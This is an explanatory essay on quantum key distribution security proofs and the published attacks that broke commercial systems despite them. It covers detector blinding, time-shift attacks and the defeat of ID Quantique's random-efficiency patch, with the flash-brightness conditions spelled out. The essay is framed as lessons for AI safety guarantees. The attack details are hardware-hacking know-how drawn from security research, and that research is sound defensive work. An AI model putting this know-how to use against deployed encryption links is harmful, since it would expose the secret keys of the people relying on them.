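# What attacks on provably secure quantum cryptography teach about safety guarantees for AI

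## What does a security proof for quantum key distribution promise?

Quantum key distribution (QKD) lets two parties agree on a secret key by sending quantum states, usually of light, and testing them for disturbance. The key is a string of random bits that only the two parties know. If it is as long as the message and they use it only once, a method called the one-time pad, the encrypted text reveals nothing about the message to anyone without the key, however powerful their computers. The difficulty has always been getting the key to both parties. Couriers can carry it, or the parties can use QKD to establish it over an optical fibre or through open air. By convention, the sender is called Alice, the receiver Bob and the eavesdropper Eve.

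Unlike most cryptography in daily use, QKD comes with a security proof. This is a theorem that a stated protocol, run on devices that match a stated model, meets a stated definition of security. Companies have sold QKD equipment on the basis of such theorems for more than twenty years. Researchers have broken some of that equipment, most famously by shining bright light into its detectors, without finding a mistake in the mathematics. Some AI researchers now hope for guarantees of a similar form about AI systems, so exactly what the theorem covers matters for AI as well.

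### The protocol

Most QKD systems use some version of BB84, which Charles Bennett of IBM and Gilles Brassard of the University of Montreal published in 1984. *Quantum cryptography* (Bennett and Brassard, 2020), a repost of that paper, describes how to encode each bit in the polarization of a single photon, the direction in which the light wave oscillates. Alice, the sender, can use either of two encodings, called bases. In the rectilinear basis, a horizontal photon stands for 0 and a vertical one for 1. In the diagonal basis, a photon polarized at 45 degrees stands for 0 and one at 135 degrees for 1.

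A receiver who measures in the basis Alice used always reads the bit correctly, while one who uses the other basis gets 0 or 1 with equal probability. This is because a photon polarized at angle α passes a filter at angle β with probability cos²(α − β), which is one half when the angles come from different bases and so differ by 45 or 135 degrees. Measuring in the wrong basis also leaves the photon polarized along the new axis, so a second measurement cannot recover the original bit. Eve cannot avoid this by copying the photon first, because quantum mechanics rules out any device that clones an unknown state.

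The protocol, in the form that systems now use, runs as follows.

1. Alice generates a string of random bits. For each one she picks a basis at random and sends a photon that encodes the bit in that basis.
2. Bob picks a basis at random for each photon, measures it and writes down the result. Many photons never reach him or fail to trigger a detector.
3. When the measuring is over, Bob announces on an ordinary public channel which photons he detected and which bases he used, though not his results. Alice tells him where their bases matched. They discard everything else, which is about half of what he detected.
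4. They choose a random sample of the bits that remain and publish the values. The share that disagrees is the error rate, from which they estimate how much Eve could know. If it is above a threshold they fixed beforehand, they abort. Otherwise they drop the published bits and carry on.
5. Alice sends Bob some extra information about her remaining string, typically the check values of an error-correcting code, and he uses it to repair his copy. They then compare a short fingerprint of the two strings and abort if the fingerprints differ.
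6. They shorten the string to remove what Eve may have learned. This step is called privacy amplification.

Here is an invented run of eight photons through the first three steps, with R for rectilinear and D for diagonal.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's bit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Alice's basis | R | D | R | R | D | D | R | D |
| Bob's basis | R | R | R | D | D | D | D | R |
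| Bob's result | 1 | random | 0 | random | 1 | 0 | random | random |
| Kept bit | 1 | | 0 | | 1 | 0 | | |

Bennett and Brassard's original version stopped at the fourth step. They suggested comparing perhaps a third of the kept bits and, if every comparison agreed, using the rest as a one-time pad. That rule is too strict for real hardware, where imperfect optics and noisy detectors produce some errors even when nobody is listening. Alice and Bob cannot tell those errors from Eve's, so they have to tolerate a few and assume Eve caused them all, which is why they need steps five and six.

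A toy case shows how privacy amplification works. Suppose Eve knows one bit of a pair but not the other. Alice and Bob replace the pair with a single bit that is 0 if the two are equal and 1 if they differ. The bit Eve knows now tells her nothing about the result. Real systems do this on a large scale. One party picks a hash function at random from a suitable family and announces it, and both apply it to the whole string (Tupkary, Tan and colleagues, 2025, *Security proofs for practical QKD*). The Leftover Hashing Lemma guarantees that the output is almost uniform and almost independent of Eve's information, provided she was uncertain enough about the input relative to the length of the output. The task of a security proof is largely to show, from the error rate, how uncertain she was.

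The public channel needs some protection too. Eve may read everything on it, but if she could forge messages, she could impersonate Alice and Bob to each other and end up sharing a separate key with each. Bennett and Brassard proposed adding a tag to each message, computed with a small secret that Alice and Bob already share. Tagging uses up the secret, but Alice and Bob can replace it with fresh bits from the quantum channel. So QKD turns a short shared secret into a long one, and two people who share no secret at the start cannot use it safely against an active opponent.

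### The simplest attack

Eve's most obvious attack is to measure every photon on its way to Bob and send him a replacement polarized to match her result.

She does not know Alice's bases, so she picks the wrong one half the time. When she picks the right one, the replacement is identical to the original and goes unnoticed. When she picks the wrong one, she gets a random bit and sends a photon in the wrong basis. Alice and Bob keep only the positions where Bob used Alice's basis. In those positions, Bob's measurement of a wrong-basis photon is random, so it disagrees with Alice's bit half the time. The error rate is therefore 1/2 × 1/2, or 25%.

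A 25% error rate is easy to detect. The chance that a sample of 20 bits shows no errors is about 0.3%, and for a sample of 100 it is about 3 in 10 trillion.

If Eve intercepts only 12% of the photons and lets the others through, the error rate is 3%, which Alice and Bob might put down to their equipment. Once they announce their bases, she knows which of her measurements used the right basis, and she has about 6% of the kept bits. No test of the error rate alone can rule out this kind of spying, since some errors are always present. Alice and Bob can instead bound how much she knows and shorten the key accordingly.

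Removing 6% would be enough if Eve were limited to this attack. Bennett and Brassard stated a more general bound. If an eavesdropper must measure each photon before learning its basis, and gains b bits of expected information from it, she causes a disagreement with probability at least b/2. An error rate of 3% therefore again limits her expected information to 6%. But Eve could also delay her measurement. She could let each photon interact with a small quantum system of her own, store these systems, listen to the public discussion, and only then choose one joint measurement of them all. For many years, nobody had a rigorous proof of security against an opponent who could do anything quantum mechanics permits.

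### From the error rate to the length of the key

Several such proofs appeared in the late 1990s. The one that people usually teach is a short argument from 2000 by Shor and Preskill, in *Simple Proof of Security of the BB84 Quantum Key Distribution Protocol*. In the limit of very long runs, it allows Alice and Bob to extract secret bits at the rate

r = 1 − 2h(e)

per kept, unsampled bit, where e is the error rate and h is the binary entropy function, h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). The function measures how uncertain one is about an event of probability e. It is 0 when e is 0 and reaches 1 when e is one half.

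The formula subtracts h(e) twice. The first h(e) is for error correction, because Alice has to reveal at least that many bits per position for Bob to repair his string, and Eve hears them. The second is for privacy amplification. If e = 3%, h(e) is about 0.194 and r is about 0.61, so out of 100,000 bits Alice and Bob give up about 19,400 for error correction and another 19,400 for privacy amplification, and keep about 61,000. The second deduction is more than three times what Eve could have learned from the measure-and-resend attack, because it has to cover every attack, including those nobody has thought of.

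The rate falls from about 0.84 at an error rate of 1% to 0.43 at 5% and 0.20 at 8%, and it reaches zero near 11%. This proof yields no key above that point, so it yields none when Eve measures everything and causes an error rate of 25%.

Shor and Preskill's argument explains why the errors that Alice and Bob can see limit what Eve can know. It begins with a different protocol, one that nobody needs to build. Alice prepares pairs of photons in a maximally entangled state, keeps one of each pair and sends Bob the other. If the pairs arrive undamaged, Alice and Bob get identical random results when they measure, and quantum theory implies that no third system can be correlated with those results. A pair can be damaged in two ways. A bit flip makes the results disagree. A phase flip leaves the results unchanged but would make them disagree if Alice and Bob measured in the other basis, and Eve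 causes phase flips when she learns the bit. Alice and Bob test both bases at random, so they can estimate both error rates. Eve does not know in advance which photons they will test, so she cannot disturb those photons less than the rest, and the chance that the sample misleads Alice and Bob by a given margin shrinks exponentially with its size.

If the error rates are low enough, a quantum error-correcting code could repair both kinds of damage, with each repair using up a fraction h(e) of the pairs. The result would be nearly perfect pairs and therefore a nearly perfect key. Shor and Preskill use a family of codes in which bit flips and phase flips are repaired separately. Bob needs only the bit values, so he can skip the phase repair, and Alice need not send him the information for it. If Alice also measures her photons before sending the others, the protocol becomes BB84 with ordinary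 error correction and ordinary privacy amplification, which requires no quantum computer. Daniel Gottesman and John Preskill explain in *Secure quantum key distribution using squeezed states* (2000) that what Eve could learn depends on how well Alice and Bob could have carried out quantum error correction, whether or not they actually did.

The best-known security proof in 2000, by Shor and Preskill, requires a source that emits exactly one photon at a time, as they acknowledged at the end of their paper. Most experiments then used weak laser pulses, which sometimes contain two or more photons, and no known proof covered them. Theorists later extended the proofs to such sources.

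### What "secure" means

A guarantee about the key that a particular machine produces in a finite run requires a definition of security that includes a number, ε (epsilon), because a rate for infinitely long runs doesn't cover that key.

The definition compares two situations. In the real one, the protocol has run and Alice, Bob and Eve hold whatever they hold. In the ideal one, Alice and Bob have received identical, perfectly random keys that have no connection with anything in Eve's possession, and everything else is the same. In the form that Tupkary and colleagues give for a protocol with a fixed key length, the protocol is ε-secure if, for every attack,

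Pr[accept] × d(real, ideal) ≤ ε

where Pr[accept] is the probability that Alice and Bob do not abort, and the two states describe the runs in which they accept. The symbol d stands for the trace distance, a measure of how different two quantum states are. It runs from 0 for identical states to 1 for perfectly distinguishable ones, and it equals the largest difference in probability that any measurement whatever could show between them. (Some authors leave out a factor of one half in the distance, which changes ε by at most a factor of two.)

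Because of that last property, using the real key instead of a perfect one raises the probability of any bad outcome, such as a thief getting into a bank account protected by the key, by at most ε. Ferradini, Sandfuchs and colleagues (2025) show this in *Defining Security in Quantum Key Distribution* and argue that ε can be read as the maximum probability of a security failure, like the tiny but nonzero chance of collapse that an engineer accepts in a bridge. The value of ε cannot be exactly zero, since Eve might guess every basis correctly by luck.

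A typical value of ε is 10⁻¹⁰, or one in ten billion, for one run of the protocol. Failure probabilities add up, so the bound for n runs is nε. A machine that produced a key every second for ten years would complete about 300 million runs, and with ε at 10⁻¹⁰ the bound for all of them would be about 3%, which is probably too high for a bank. Alice and Bob can choose a much smaller ε, because the number of signals they must exchange grows only very slowly as ε shrinks. At 10⁻¹⁵, the bound for the same ten years is about 3 in 10 million.

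The definition guarantees a small probability that Alice and Bob accept and the key is also bad. It does not guarantee that, if they accept, Eve almost certainly knows nothing, as both Tupkary and colleagues and Ferradini and colleagues point out. Suppose Eve measures every photon, as in the earlier attack, and Alice and Bob insist on a flawless sample of 100 bits. They will accept about 3 times in 10 trillion. In those rare cases, Eve holds about half of the remaining bits, and Alice and Bob see no reason to shorten the key because they measured an error rate of zero. The probability of accepting a bad key is the right quantity for someone deciding whether to install the system, but a successful run is not, taken alone, evidence that nobody was listening.

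Horace Yuen, a long-standing critic of the definition, observed that an ε-secure key may be far easier to guess than a perfect one. Eve's chance of guessing a perfect 100,000-bit key is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, whereas an ε of 10⁻¹⁰ only guarantees that her chance is below roughly 10⁻¹⁰. Ferradini and colleagues accept the arithmetic but deny that it matters. They seem to be right, because the users agreed to a one-in-ten-billion chance when they chose ε.

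The security definition does not guarantee that Alice and Bob will get a key. A protocol that always aborts is perfectly secure but useless, so designers separately require that the protocol usually succeed when nobody attacks. Eve can always stop Alice and Bob from getting a key, for example by cutting the fibre.

Users can measure how often the protocol succeeds on a quiet line, but they cannot establish secrecy by experiment, because Alice and Bob have no access to Eve's records and she could try infinitely many attacks. Even a thousand failed attacks in the laboratory would be little evidence that the next one would fail. The claim of secrecy therefore has to come from a theorem, whose conclusion depends on its premises.

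### Compared with hard mathematical problems

Most cryptography on the internet instead assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. RSA, a widely used scheme, is safe only as long as nobody can factor very large numbers efficiently. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and in the 1990s Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could do it quickly. Ferradini and colleagues add that even if the hardness assumption is true, the usual guarantee is only that an attacker's chance of success falls rapidly as keys get longer. It gives no explicit bound on that chance for the key length in use, and choosing the length is partly educated guesswork.

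A disclosure in December 2026 illustrates the contrast. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found long-standing weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). According to the companies, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the "post-quantum" standards that NIST, the US standards institute, has issued to replace older schemes. Still, Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026) that the National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption.

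The replacements also rest on problems that people believe are hard. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) covered four papers that Anthropic had released days earlier on the lattice problems behind two of the new standards. One describes new quantum attacks on these problems, which would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three support the standards' security. This is reassuring, and confidence in a hard problem normally grows this way, as capable people try to solve it and fail.

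If Alice and Bob use a QKD key as a one-time pad, no discovery about factoring or lattices can weaken it. The bound ε holds against unlimited computing power and does not get worse with time, whereas someone who records an RSA-encrypted message today can wait twenty years for a better computer to decrypt it. If Alice and Bob use the key in an ordinary cipher instead, so that they need less of it, they are again relying on a problem being hard to solve. Not having to limit the attacker's computing power is an advantage, but a cryptographer may still have to make other assumptions.

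### The assumptions

Ferradini and colleagues set out what a standard proof requires. With their entry on devices split up, the list comes to this:

- Alice's source sends the states that the protocol specifies.
- Bob's detectors perform the measurements that the protocol specifies, and respond to nothing else.
- The random choices of bits, bases and samples follow the specified distribution, and Eve has no information about them.
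- Nothing leaves the two laboratories except what the protocol sends out, and Eve cannot reach inside. The computers there do their sums correctly.
- The classical channel is authenticated: Eve can read or block messages but cannot forge them undetected.
- Quantum theory is correct, and also complete, in the sense that nobody can obtain information by means that the theory leaves out.

The secrecy claim requires no assumptions about the fibre between the laboratories, which Eve may tamper with freely, but it requires many about the equipment at either end. A proof takes as given a mathematical description of the sources, detectors and laboratories, called the device model.

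Few people worry that quantum theory is wrong, and authentication has its own mathematical proof, though it requires a short shared secret. The assumptions about equipment are more worrying because they concern particular devices that somebody built, and the measure-and-resend attack shows how much depends on them. In that attack, Eve causes a 25% error rate because she doesn't know the bases. If she can predict Alice's random numbers, she measures every photon in the right basis and causes no errors. If Alice's source emits a second photon with the same polarization, Eve can keep it until Alice announces the basis. If Eve controls which of Bob's detectors responds, as she can by detector blinding, she can make his results agree with hers. In each case Alice and Bob measure a low error rate, apply the formula correctly and end up with a key that Eve knows in part or in full.

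A small deviation from the model does not necessarily invalidate the security guarantee, as long as its size is known and the proof accounts for it. If a random number generator is slightly biased, one can add the probability that its output differs from the ideal to ε. Shor and Preskill mention a proof by Michael Ben-Or that covers sources sufficiently close to single-photon ones. The trouble comes from deviations that nobody has included in the model. Alfassi, Gelles and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity of Quantum Key Distribution Implementations*, regard some mismatch as inevitable. The simplest proofs deal with qubits, which are abstract systems with two basic states. Engineers build them out of photons, which also have an arrival time and may arrive two or three at a time. A receiver that treats a late photon like a punctual one is already making a measurement that the ideal protocol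 does not include.

The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein has argued that the theorem requires laboratories to be perfectly shielded, which physics forbids because every physical system acts on its surroundings through electromagnetic and gravitational fields. Ferradini and colleagues answer that this holds for classical fields but not for quantum ones. If shielding were impossible, they say, quantum error correction would be impossible as well, and experiments suggest that it works. This is a fair reply to the claim that the shielding assumption can never be true, but it does not help a buyer find out whether the assumption is true of a particular device.

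The people who write the proofs don't claim to show that the real equipment matches their model. Tupkary and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with gaps inside the published proofs, start from a mathematical model of the equipment. They treat building that model and checking it against the real system as a separate job that comes first.

The guarantee therefore depends on every assumption in the list. If one fails, the theorem is still true but does not apply to the machine, and ε no longer bounds the user's risk. ε does not include the chance that an assumption is false. Suppose an engineer thinks there is one chance in a thousand that Eve can steer Bob's detectors by some route outside the device model. The engineer can then conclude only that the risk is at most about one in a thousand, and improving ε from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹⁵ will hardly change that bound.

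## How did bright light break commercial systems, and did the patch hold?

In 2010 a group of physicists showed that the standard assumption about Bob's detectors was false for two commercial QKD systems. Eve could control which detector responded, and when, by shining bright light into the receiver. She could then learn the whole key without raising the error rate.

### From photon counter to light meter

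Most QKD systems of the time detected single photons with semiconductor devices called avalanche photodiodes. The electronics hold the diode slightly above a critical voltage, called the breakdown voltage. When the diode absorbs a photon, an electron comes loose, and the electric field accelerates it until it frees others, which free more in turn. This avalanche produces a current large enough to measure. Once the current crosses a fixed threshold, the electronics record a detection, or click, and briefly lower the voltage to stop the avalanche.

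Physicists call this Geiger mode. Below the breakdown voltage, the same diode works in linear mode, where its current is proportional to the light falling on it, as in a light meter. One photon then produces far too little current to cross the threshold, but a bright flash can still cross it, and the electronics record the same click as they would for a photon. Alfassi and colleagues describe linear mode as an undesired mode that an attacker can force the detector into.

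The diodes in the commercial systems were already in linear mode most of the time. To avoid false clicks, called dark counts, the electronics raised the voltage above breakdown only in short windows, called gates, when a photon was due. Eve has to keep the diodes in linear mode during the gates too, which she does by shining steady bright light on them, a technique called detector blinding. The light drives a constant current through each diode and a resistor in its power supply. The resistor takes up part of the voltage, so the diode stays below breakdown even when a gate opens. It no longer responds to single photons or produces dark counts, but it clicks whenever Eve adds a bright enough flash.

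### Why wrong guesses look like lost signals

With Bob's detectors blind, Eve returns to the measure-and-resend attack. She measures with a copy of Bob's receiver and sends him bright flashes instead of single photons.

In the original attack, Eve's wrong guesses cause errors because a single photon cannot split between Bob's two detectors and ends up in one of them at random. A bright flash does split, and Eve sets its brightness so that a whole flash crosses the threshold but half a flash does not. If Bob uses Eve's basis, all the light falls on one detector, which clicks. If he uses the other basis, half the light falls on each detector, neither clicks, and Bob records nothing.

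Bob therefore detects a signal only when his basis matches Eve's, and his bit then equals hers. He and Alice keep only the bits for which their bases match, so Eve has also used the same basis for those bits. She therefore reads Alice's bits correctly, and her attack adds no errors. She listens to the public discussion, applies the same error correction and privacy amplification as Bob, and gets the same key.

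Half of Eve's flashes produce no click, but Alice and Bob expect to lose most of their signals. If the fibre delivers one photon in ten and Bob's detectors register one in ten of those, he expects to detect 1% of what Alice sends. Eve avoids the fibre loss by sitting next to Alice, so she detects 10% with equally poor detectors. Half of her flashes make Bob's detectors click, which would give him a 5% detection rate, so she has to discard most of her results to bring it down to the 1% he expects.

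*Random Variation of Detector Efficiency* (Lim, Walenta and colleagues, 2014) traces the failure to a premise of the security proofs, that the probability of detecting a signal is independent of the basis in which Bob measures it. Without that premise, the bits that Alice and Bob sample may not represent the signals that Alice sent, so a low error rate in the sample no longer limits what Eve knows.

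### A precursor: shifting the arrival time

The first successful attack on a commercial QKD system exploited the timing of photons rather than bright light. A receiver usually has one detector for 0 and another for 1, and manufacturers cannot make two identical ones. Gated detectors may therefore be most sensitive at slightly different moments. In *Time-shift attack in practical quantum cryptosystems*, Qi, Fung and colleagues proposed that Eve exploit this by making each photon arrive a little early or a little late, without measuring it. If Bob announces that he detected a photon that arrived when the detector for 0 was much more sensitive than the other, his bit is probably 0.

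Members of the same University of Toronto group then tried the attack on a modified system from the Swiss company ID Quantique (Zhao, Fung and colleagues, 2007, *Quantum hacking*). At one arrival time, the detector for 0 registered 10,992 signals and the detector for 1 registered 1,541. At another, the counts were 1,231 and 4,059. Eve could correctly guess about 88% of the bits in the first case and 77% in the second from the arrival time alone, which she had chosen. Using the usual formula, which ignores the attack, Alice and Bob would have extracted 1,297 bits and believed them secret. Given what Eve knew, they could have extracted at most 1,131 secret bits.

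This experiment breached the guarantee, but only modestly. Eve got partial information, and the detector mismatch was this large after only 106 of 2,844 runs (about 4%) of the system's own calibration routine. The team had also replaced the laser and added a length of special fibre, though they argued that Eve could achieve the same effects from outside. *Timing attacks on practical quantum cryptographic systems* (2012) lists several such weaknesses in the experiment but credits it with setting off much of the hacking research that followed.

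Zhao and colleagues concluded that countermeasures usually exist once an attack is known but may open new loopholes, and both points turned out to be true of blinding.

### Two products under remote control

In *Hacking commercial quantum cryptography systems by tailored bright illumination* (2010), Lydersen, Wiechers and colleagues examined ID Quantique's Clavis2 and MagiQ Technologies' QPN 5505. They blinded the detectors in both systems, then measured how each detector responded to flashes of different brightness.

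A blinded detector never clicks below a certain brightness, P_never, and always clicks above a somewhat higher one, P_always. In between, it clicks some of the time. For perfect eavesdropping, a flash that is strong enough to trigger the least sensitive detector must, when halved, be too weak to trigger the most sensitive one. Lydersen and colleagues wrote this as

max P_always < 2 × min P_never

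where the maximum and minimum run over Bob's detectors. The factor of two comes from the equal split when the bases differ. In Clavis2, the highest P_always was about 1.4 times the lowest P_never. In QPN 5505, the ratio was about 1.6 over most of the range they tested. Both systems met the condition.

The team sketched a complete eavesdropping device but did not build one for either product. They considered the attack clearly feasible and thought it more useful to work on closing the loophole. They showed that they could control the detectors in commercial equipment, but the theft of a key from these products is an inference from that result. The inference is strong, since Eve otherwise needs only a copy of Bob's receiver and a suitable light source.

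The team told both companies before publishing. MagiQ replied that it had discontinued QPN 5505, and the team could not get newer models to test. According to the paper, ID Quantique, which had lent the team equipment, had introduced countermeasures by then. However, the patch that outsiders later tested dates from 2014.

The problem extended beyond BB84. If Eve can reproduce her own detections in Bob's receiver, it doesn't matter how Alice and Bob process the results. In *Tailored bright illumination attack on distributed-phase-reference protocols*, Lydersen, Skaar and Makarov (2010) worked out on paper how she could do this in two protocols that encode bits quite differently. They found one plainly vulnerable, and the other vulnerable if its detectors have suitable thresholds.

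### A complete attack on a working link

In *Full-field implementation of a perfect eavesdropper on a quantum cryptography system*, Gerhardt, Liu and colleagues (2010) carried out the whole attack on a research system rather than a commercial one. The system ran over 290 metres of fibre through four buildings at the National University of Singapore. Alice produced entangled pairs of photons, measured one photon from each pair and sent the other to Bob. The team placed Eve in the middle of the line without changing the settings of Alice's or Bob's equipment.

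In a five-minute test, Eve sent Bob 8.7 million flashes, of which 99.75% produced a click and none produced a click in the wrong detector alone. Almost no flashes were lost in this system because Eve could control Bob's basis as well as his bit. His receiver selected the basis with a beam splitter, a partly reflecting mirror that sends each photon one way or the other at random, but a bright flash goes both ways at once. Eve could therefore set the brightness so that only the detector she wanted crossed its threshold.

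The team then ran ordinary key exchanges, some with Eve on the line and some without. The error rate stayed at the system's normal 5 to 6%, and the key rates did not change noticeably. In one five-minute session with Eve present, Alice and Bob had 393,323 bits after comparing bases, from which they distilled a final key of 218,462 bits. In every session she attacked, Eve used her detections and the public messages to produce a string identical to Bob's before error correction, so she could compute the final key too.

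One of Bob's four detectors needed much brighter flashes than the others, so the simplest form of the attack gave Eve slightly less than the full key, and the team had to refine it. They also aligned Eve's equipment with Bob's by hand before the attack, though they say a real attacker could do this unobtrusively. Eve delayed the signals by 212 billionths of a second, but Alice and Bob didn't notice because they used the arriving photons to synchronize their clocks. The experiment showed that an attacker could exploit the loophole in practice, with components that anyone can buy.

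### Would correct settings have been enough?

Yuan, Dynes and Shields, at Toshiba's laboratory in Cambridge, thought the danger was exaggerated. In *Avoiding the Detector Blinding Attack on Quantum Cryptography* (2010), they called the attack "certainly ineffective on any detectors that are operated correctly".

They had two complaints about the hacked products. The first was the resistor in the power supply, which they considered unnecessary in gated detectors. Without it, steady light did not blind their own detector. The second was the threshold for registering a click, which they said was more than twice as high as necessary in Clavis2. Opening a gate produces a small electrical spike even in the dark, and the threshold has to be just high enough to ignore it. With the threshold set there, their detector resisted blinding even with a resistor of the size used in Clavis2. With the threshold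 twice as high, it went blind. Each gate briefly increases the diode's response to the steady light, and if the threshold is low, this alone makes the detector click at every gate instead of falling silent. As an extra precaution, they suggested monitoring the current through the diode, which bright light makes abnormally large.

Lydersen, Wiechers and colleagues (2010), in *Reply to "Avoiding the Detector Blinding Attack on Quantum Cryptography"*, pointed out that they had used Clavis2 with its factory settings. They had also removed the resistor from its detectors and still blinded them in several ways. In one, strong light warms the diode, which raises its breakdown voltage until the gates no longer reach it. Eve may not even need to blind a gated detector, because it is already in linear mode between gates. A flash that arrives just after a gate can cause a click that Bob accepts. By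 then the group had taken control of all six types of avalanche detector they had examined thoroughly.

Lydersen, Makarov and Skaar (2011) responded in *Comment on "Resilience of gated avalanche photodiodes against bright illumination attacks"* that only a security proof could determine how high a current must be to count as abnormal. They also cited a new attack with flashes of fewer than 120 photons, which they expected to cause no suspicious current. Yuan, Dynes and Shields (2011), in *Reply to "Comment on 'Resilience of gated avalanche photodiodes'"*, tested this attack and measured a current more than 40 times the normal level. They added that it caused an error rate above 12%, at which Alice and Bob would abort anyway.

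Yuan and colleagues had the stronger argument about the faint attack, because they had measured what their opponents had only assumed. They were probably also right that sensible settings make blinding harder. But the guarantee that customers had received still failed. Eve could control the detector of someone who bought Clavis2 and followed the instructions, and neither the buyer nor the manufacturer could have learned from the standard security proofs where to set the threshold. Lydersen and colleagues noted that some proofs do cover receivers that respond to bright light in this way, but that those proofs give a key rate of zero for such receivers.

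The researchers wanted manufacturers to change the devices, or theorists to change the proofs, until the two matched. They proposed putting a calibrated light source inside the receiver so that Bob could check that his detectors still responded to single photons. They thought the alternative was a long series of intuitive patches, each effective only against attacks already known.

### The patch

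ID Quantique received a confidential report about the Clavis2 vulnerability in 2009, and in 2010 it applied for a patent on a countermeasure that requires no new optical parts. Bob randomly varies the efficiency of his detectors, which is the share of arriving photons that cause a click. Legitimate photons cause fewer clicks at the lower setting. Eve does not know which setting applies to a given signal, so the company hoped that her flashes would cause clicks at the wrong rates.

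Lim and colleagues, a group from the University of Geneva and ID Quantique with one member in the United States, supplied a security analysis in 2014. Bob uses two efficiencies, η₁ and a lower one η₂, and records the corresponding detection rates R₁ and R₂. He then computes

(η₁R₂ − η₂R₁) / (η₁ − η₂)

which estimates the rate of clicks that Eve has forced. Suppose the efficiencies are 10% and 5%, and one photon in ten reaches Bob. Without an attack, R₁ is 1% and R₂ is 0.5%. The two products in the numerator are equal, and the factor is zero. Now suppose Eve forces every click and her flashes work equally well at both settings, so that R₁ and R₂ are both 1%. The factor is (0.10 × 0.01 − 0.05 × 0.01) / 0.05, which is 0.01, or 1%. That is the entire detection rate, as it should be.

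| What causes Bob's clicks | R₁ | R₂ | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest photons only | 1% | 0.5% | 0 |
| Eve only, equally often at both settings | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Honest photons, plus Eve at a rate of 0.2% at both settings | 1% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Eve only, half as often at the lower setting | 1% | 0.5% | 0 |

Lim and colleagues included this factor in the formula for the length of the key. They divide it by 2R₁ and add the result to the error rate when they calculate how much privacy amplification is necessary. In the second row of the table, this adds 50 percentage points, and no key remains. In the third row, it adds 10 points. With an observed error rate of 1%, those 10 points reduce the share of bits that Alice and Bob can keep from about 0.84 to 0.42, because they must remove what Eve learned from her 0.2%.

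In the last row, Eve knows every bit and the factor is zero. Lim and colleagues excluded this case from their proof by explicitly assuming that a blinded detector's response does not depend on the efficiency setting. They thought the assumption reasonable because an attacker does best by controlling the detectors as fully as possible, and because they knew of no demonstration in which fake clicks varied with the efficiency setting. They also called it "rather restrictive" and acknowledged that it does not hold for time-shift attacks.

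Later in 2014, ID Quantique released a simpler version as a firmware update. The hardware in Clavis2 could not switch quickly between two working efficiencies, so the update left out 2% of the gates at random, making the lower efficiency zero. A click without a gate should practically never happen, so after 15 such clicks in its lifetime, the machine disabled itself and had to go back to the factory.

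The company then let outsiders test it. *Testing random-detector-efficiency countermeasure in a commercial system reveals a breakable unrealistic assumption* (Huang, Sajeed and colleagues, 2016) describes the result. Four of its authors, at the University of Waterloo in Canada, did the testing. The other two worked at ID Quantique, and one of them, Matthieu Legré, was also an author of the 2014 proof.

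The patch stopped the original attack. In that attack, the flash arrives just after the gate, so it makes little difference whether there was a gate. On one detector, the flash energy that always caused a click after a normal gate was within 1.5% of the energy that could cause one without a gate. Eve would have had almost no room for error before setting off the alarm.

But a small change to the attack defeated the patch. If the flash arrives during the gate, the extra voltage increases the diode's response enough to cross the threshold, which the flash alone would not do. Eve's flashes then cause clicks only when there is a gate, just as legitimate photons would. Lim and colleagues had foreseen this, which is why their proof uses two efficiencies above zero.

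The Waterloo team tested that version too, lowering the voltage on the detectors by hand until their efficiency roughly halved. A blinded detector needed a stronger flash to click at the lower setting, so some flashes caused a click at both settings and weaker ones only at the higher setting. If Eve mixes the two kinds in equal numbers, Bob gets half as many clicks at the lower setting, as in the last row of the table. Varying the arrival time of the flash had a similar effect. The experiment disproved the assumption on which the proof relied.

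Lim and colleagues' mathematics was correct, but theyxad replaced one false assumption about detectors with another. Their paper contains no measurements of a blinded detector, which might have exposed the error. Adding more efficiency levels is unlikely to help, because Eve can add more kinds of flash. Huang and colleagues argue that she can in principle reproduce any finite list of expected rates.

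The Waterloo researchers had an advantage over a real attacker because they could open the receiver they were attacking and measure its signals. Eve could do this only with a unit of her own. They expected the modified attack to work despite differences between units, but nobody had yet shown this on an installed line. The two-efficiency version they tested was also an imitation, since ID Quantique had not made that product. These limits matter much more for judging how easily a criminal could steal keys from a bank than for the security proof, which is supposed to hold against an opponent who knows everything about the equipment except the random choices.

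### Other ways to catch a bright light

The obvious defence is a power meter, or "watchdog", at the entrance to Bob's receiver. Lydersen and colleagues discussed one in their first paper and warned that a security proof would have to account for it, since the flashes that control a detector might be very faint. A similar defence monitors the current in the detector's diode. In *Countermeasure against detector-blinding attack with estimation of secret-key leakage*, Melkonian, Bulavkin and colleagues (2025) report that watchdogs, simple current monitors and variable attenuators worked against steady blinding light but failed when the attacker sent the light in pulses between the gates. A more detailed analysis of the current's waveform caught both kinds of attack but required complex and expensive electronics.

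Several proposals instead use Bob's measurements to look for signs of blinding. *Detection of blinding attack in quantum key distribution* (Dušek and Joshi, 2016) proposes additional measurements, like those in experiments on quantum entanglement, that would reveal the attack without any change to the device. *Preventing detector blinding attack and other strong light attacks* (Stipčević, 2014) treats blinding as an attack on the receiver's source of randomness and proposes a separate random number generator. That description fits the Singapore system well, because bright light overrode the beam splitter that was its source of randomness. But choosing the basis with a separate generator would not be enough on its own. Clavis2 already chose its bases actively, and Eve's wrong guesses there became lost signals.

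Testing the detector with a hidden lamp looks more promising, because it directly checks whether the detector is still counting photons. In *Countering detector manipulation attacks in quantum communication through detector self-testing*, Shen and Kurtsiefer (2022) placed a light-emitting diode inside the receiver and switched it on at times Eve could not predict. A short, faint pulse from the diode made a normal detector click 93.4% of the time. When they blinded the detector and controlled it with flashes, as Eve would, it clicked 0.3% of the time, and those clicks came from the flashes.

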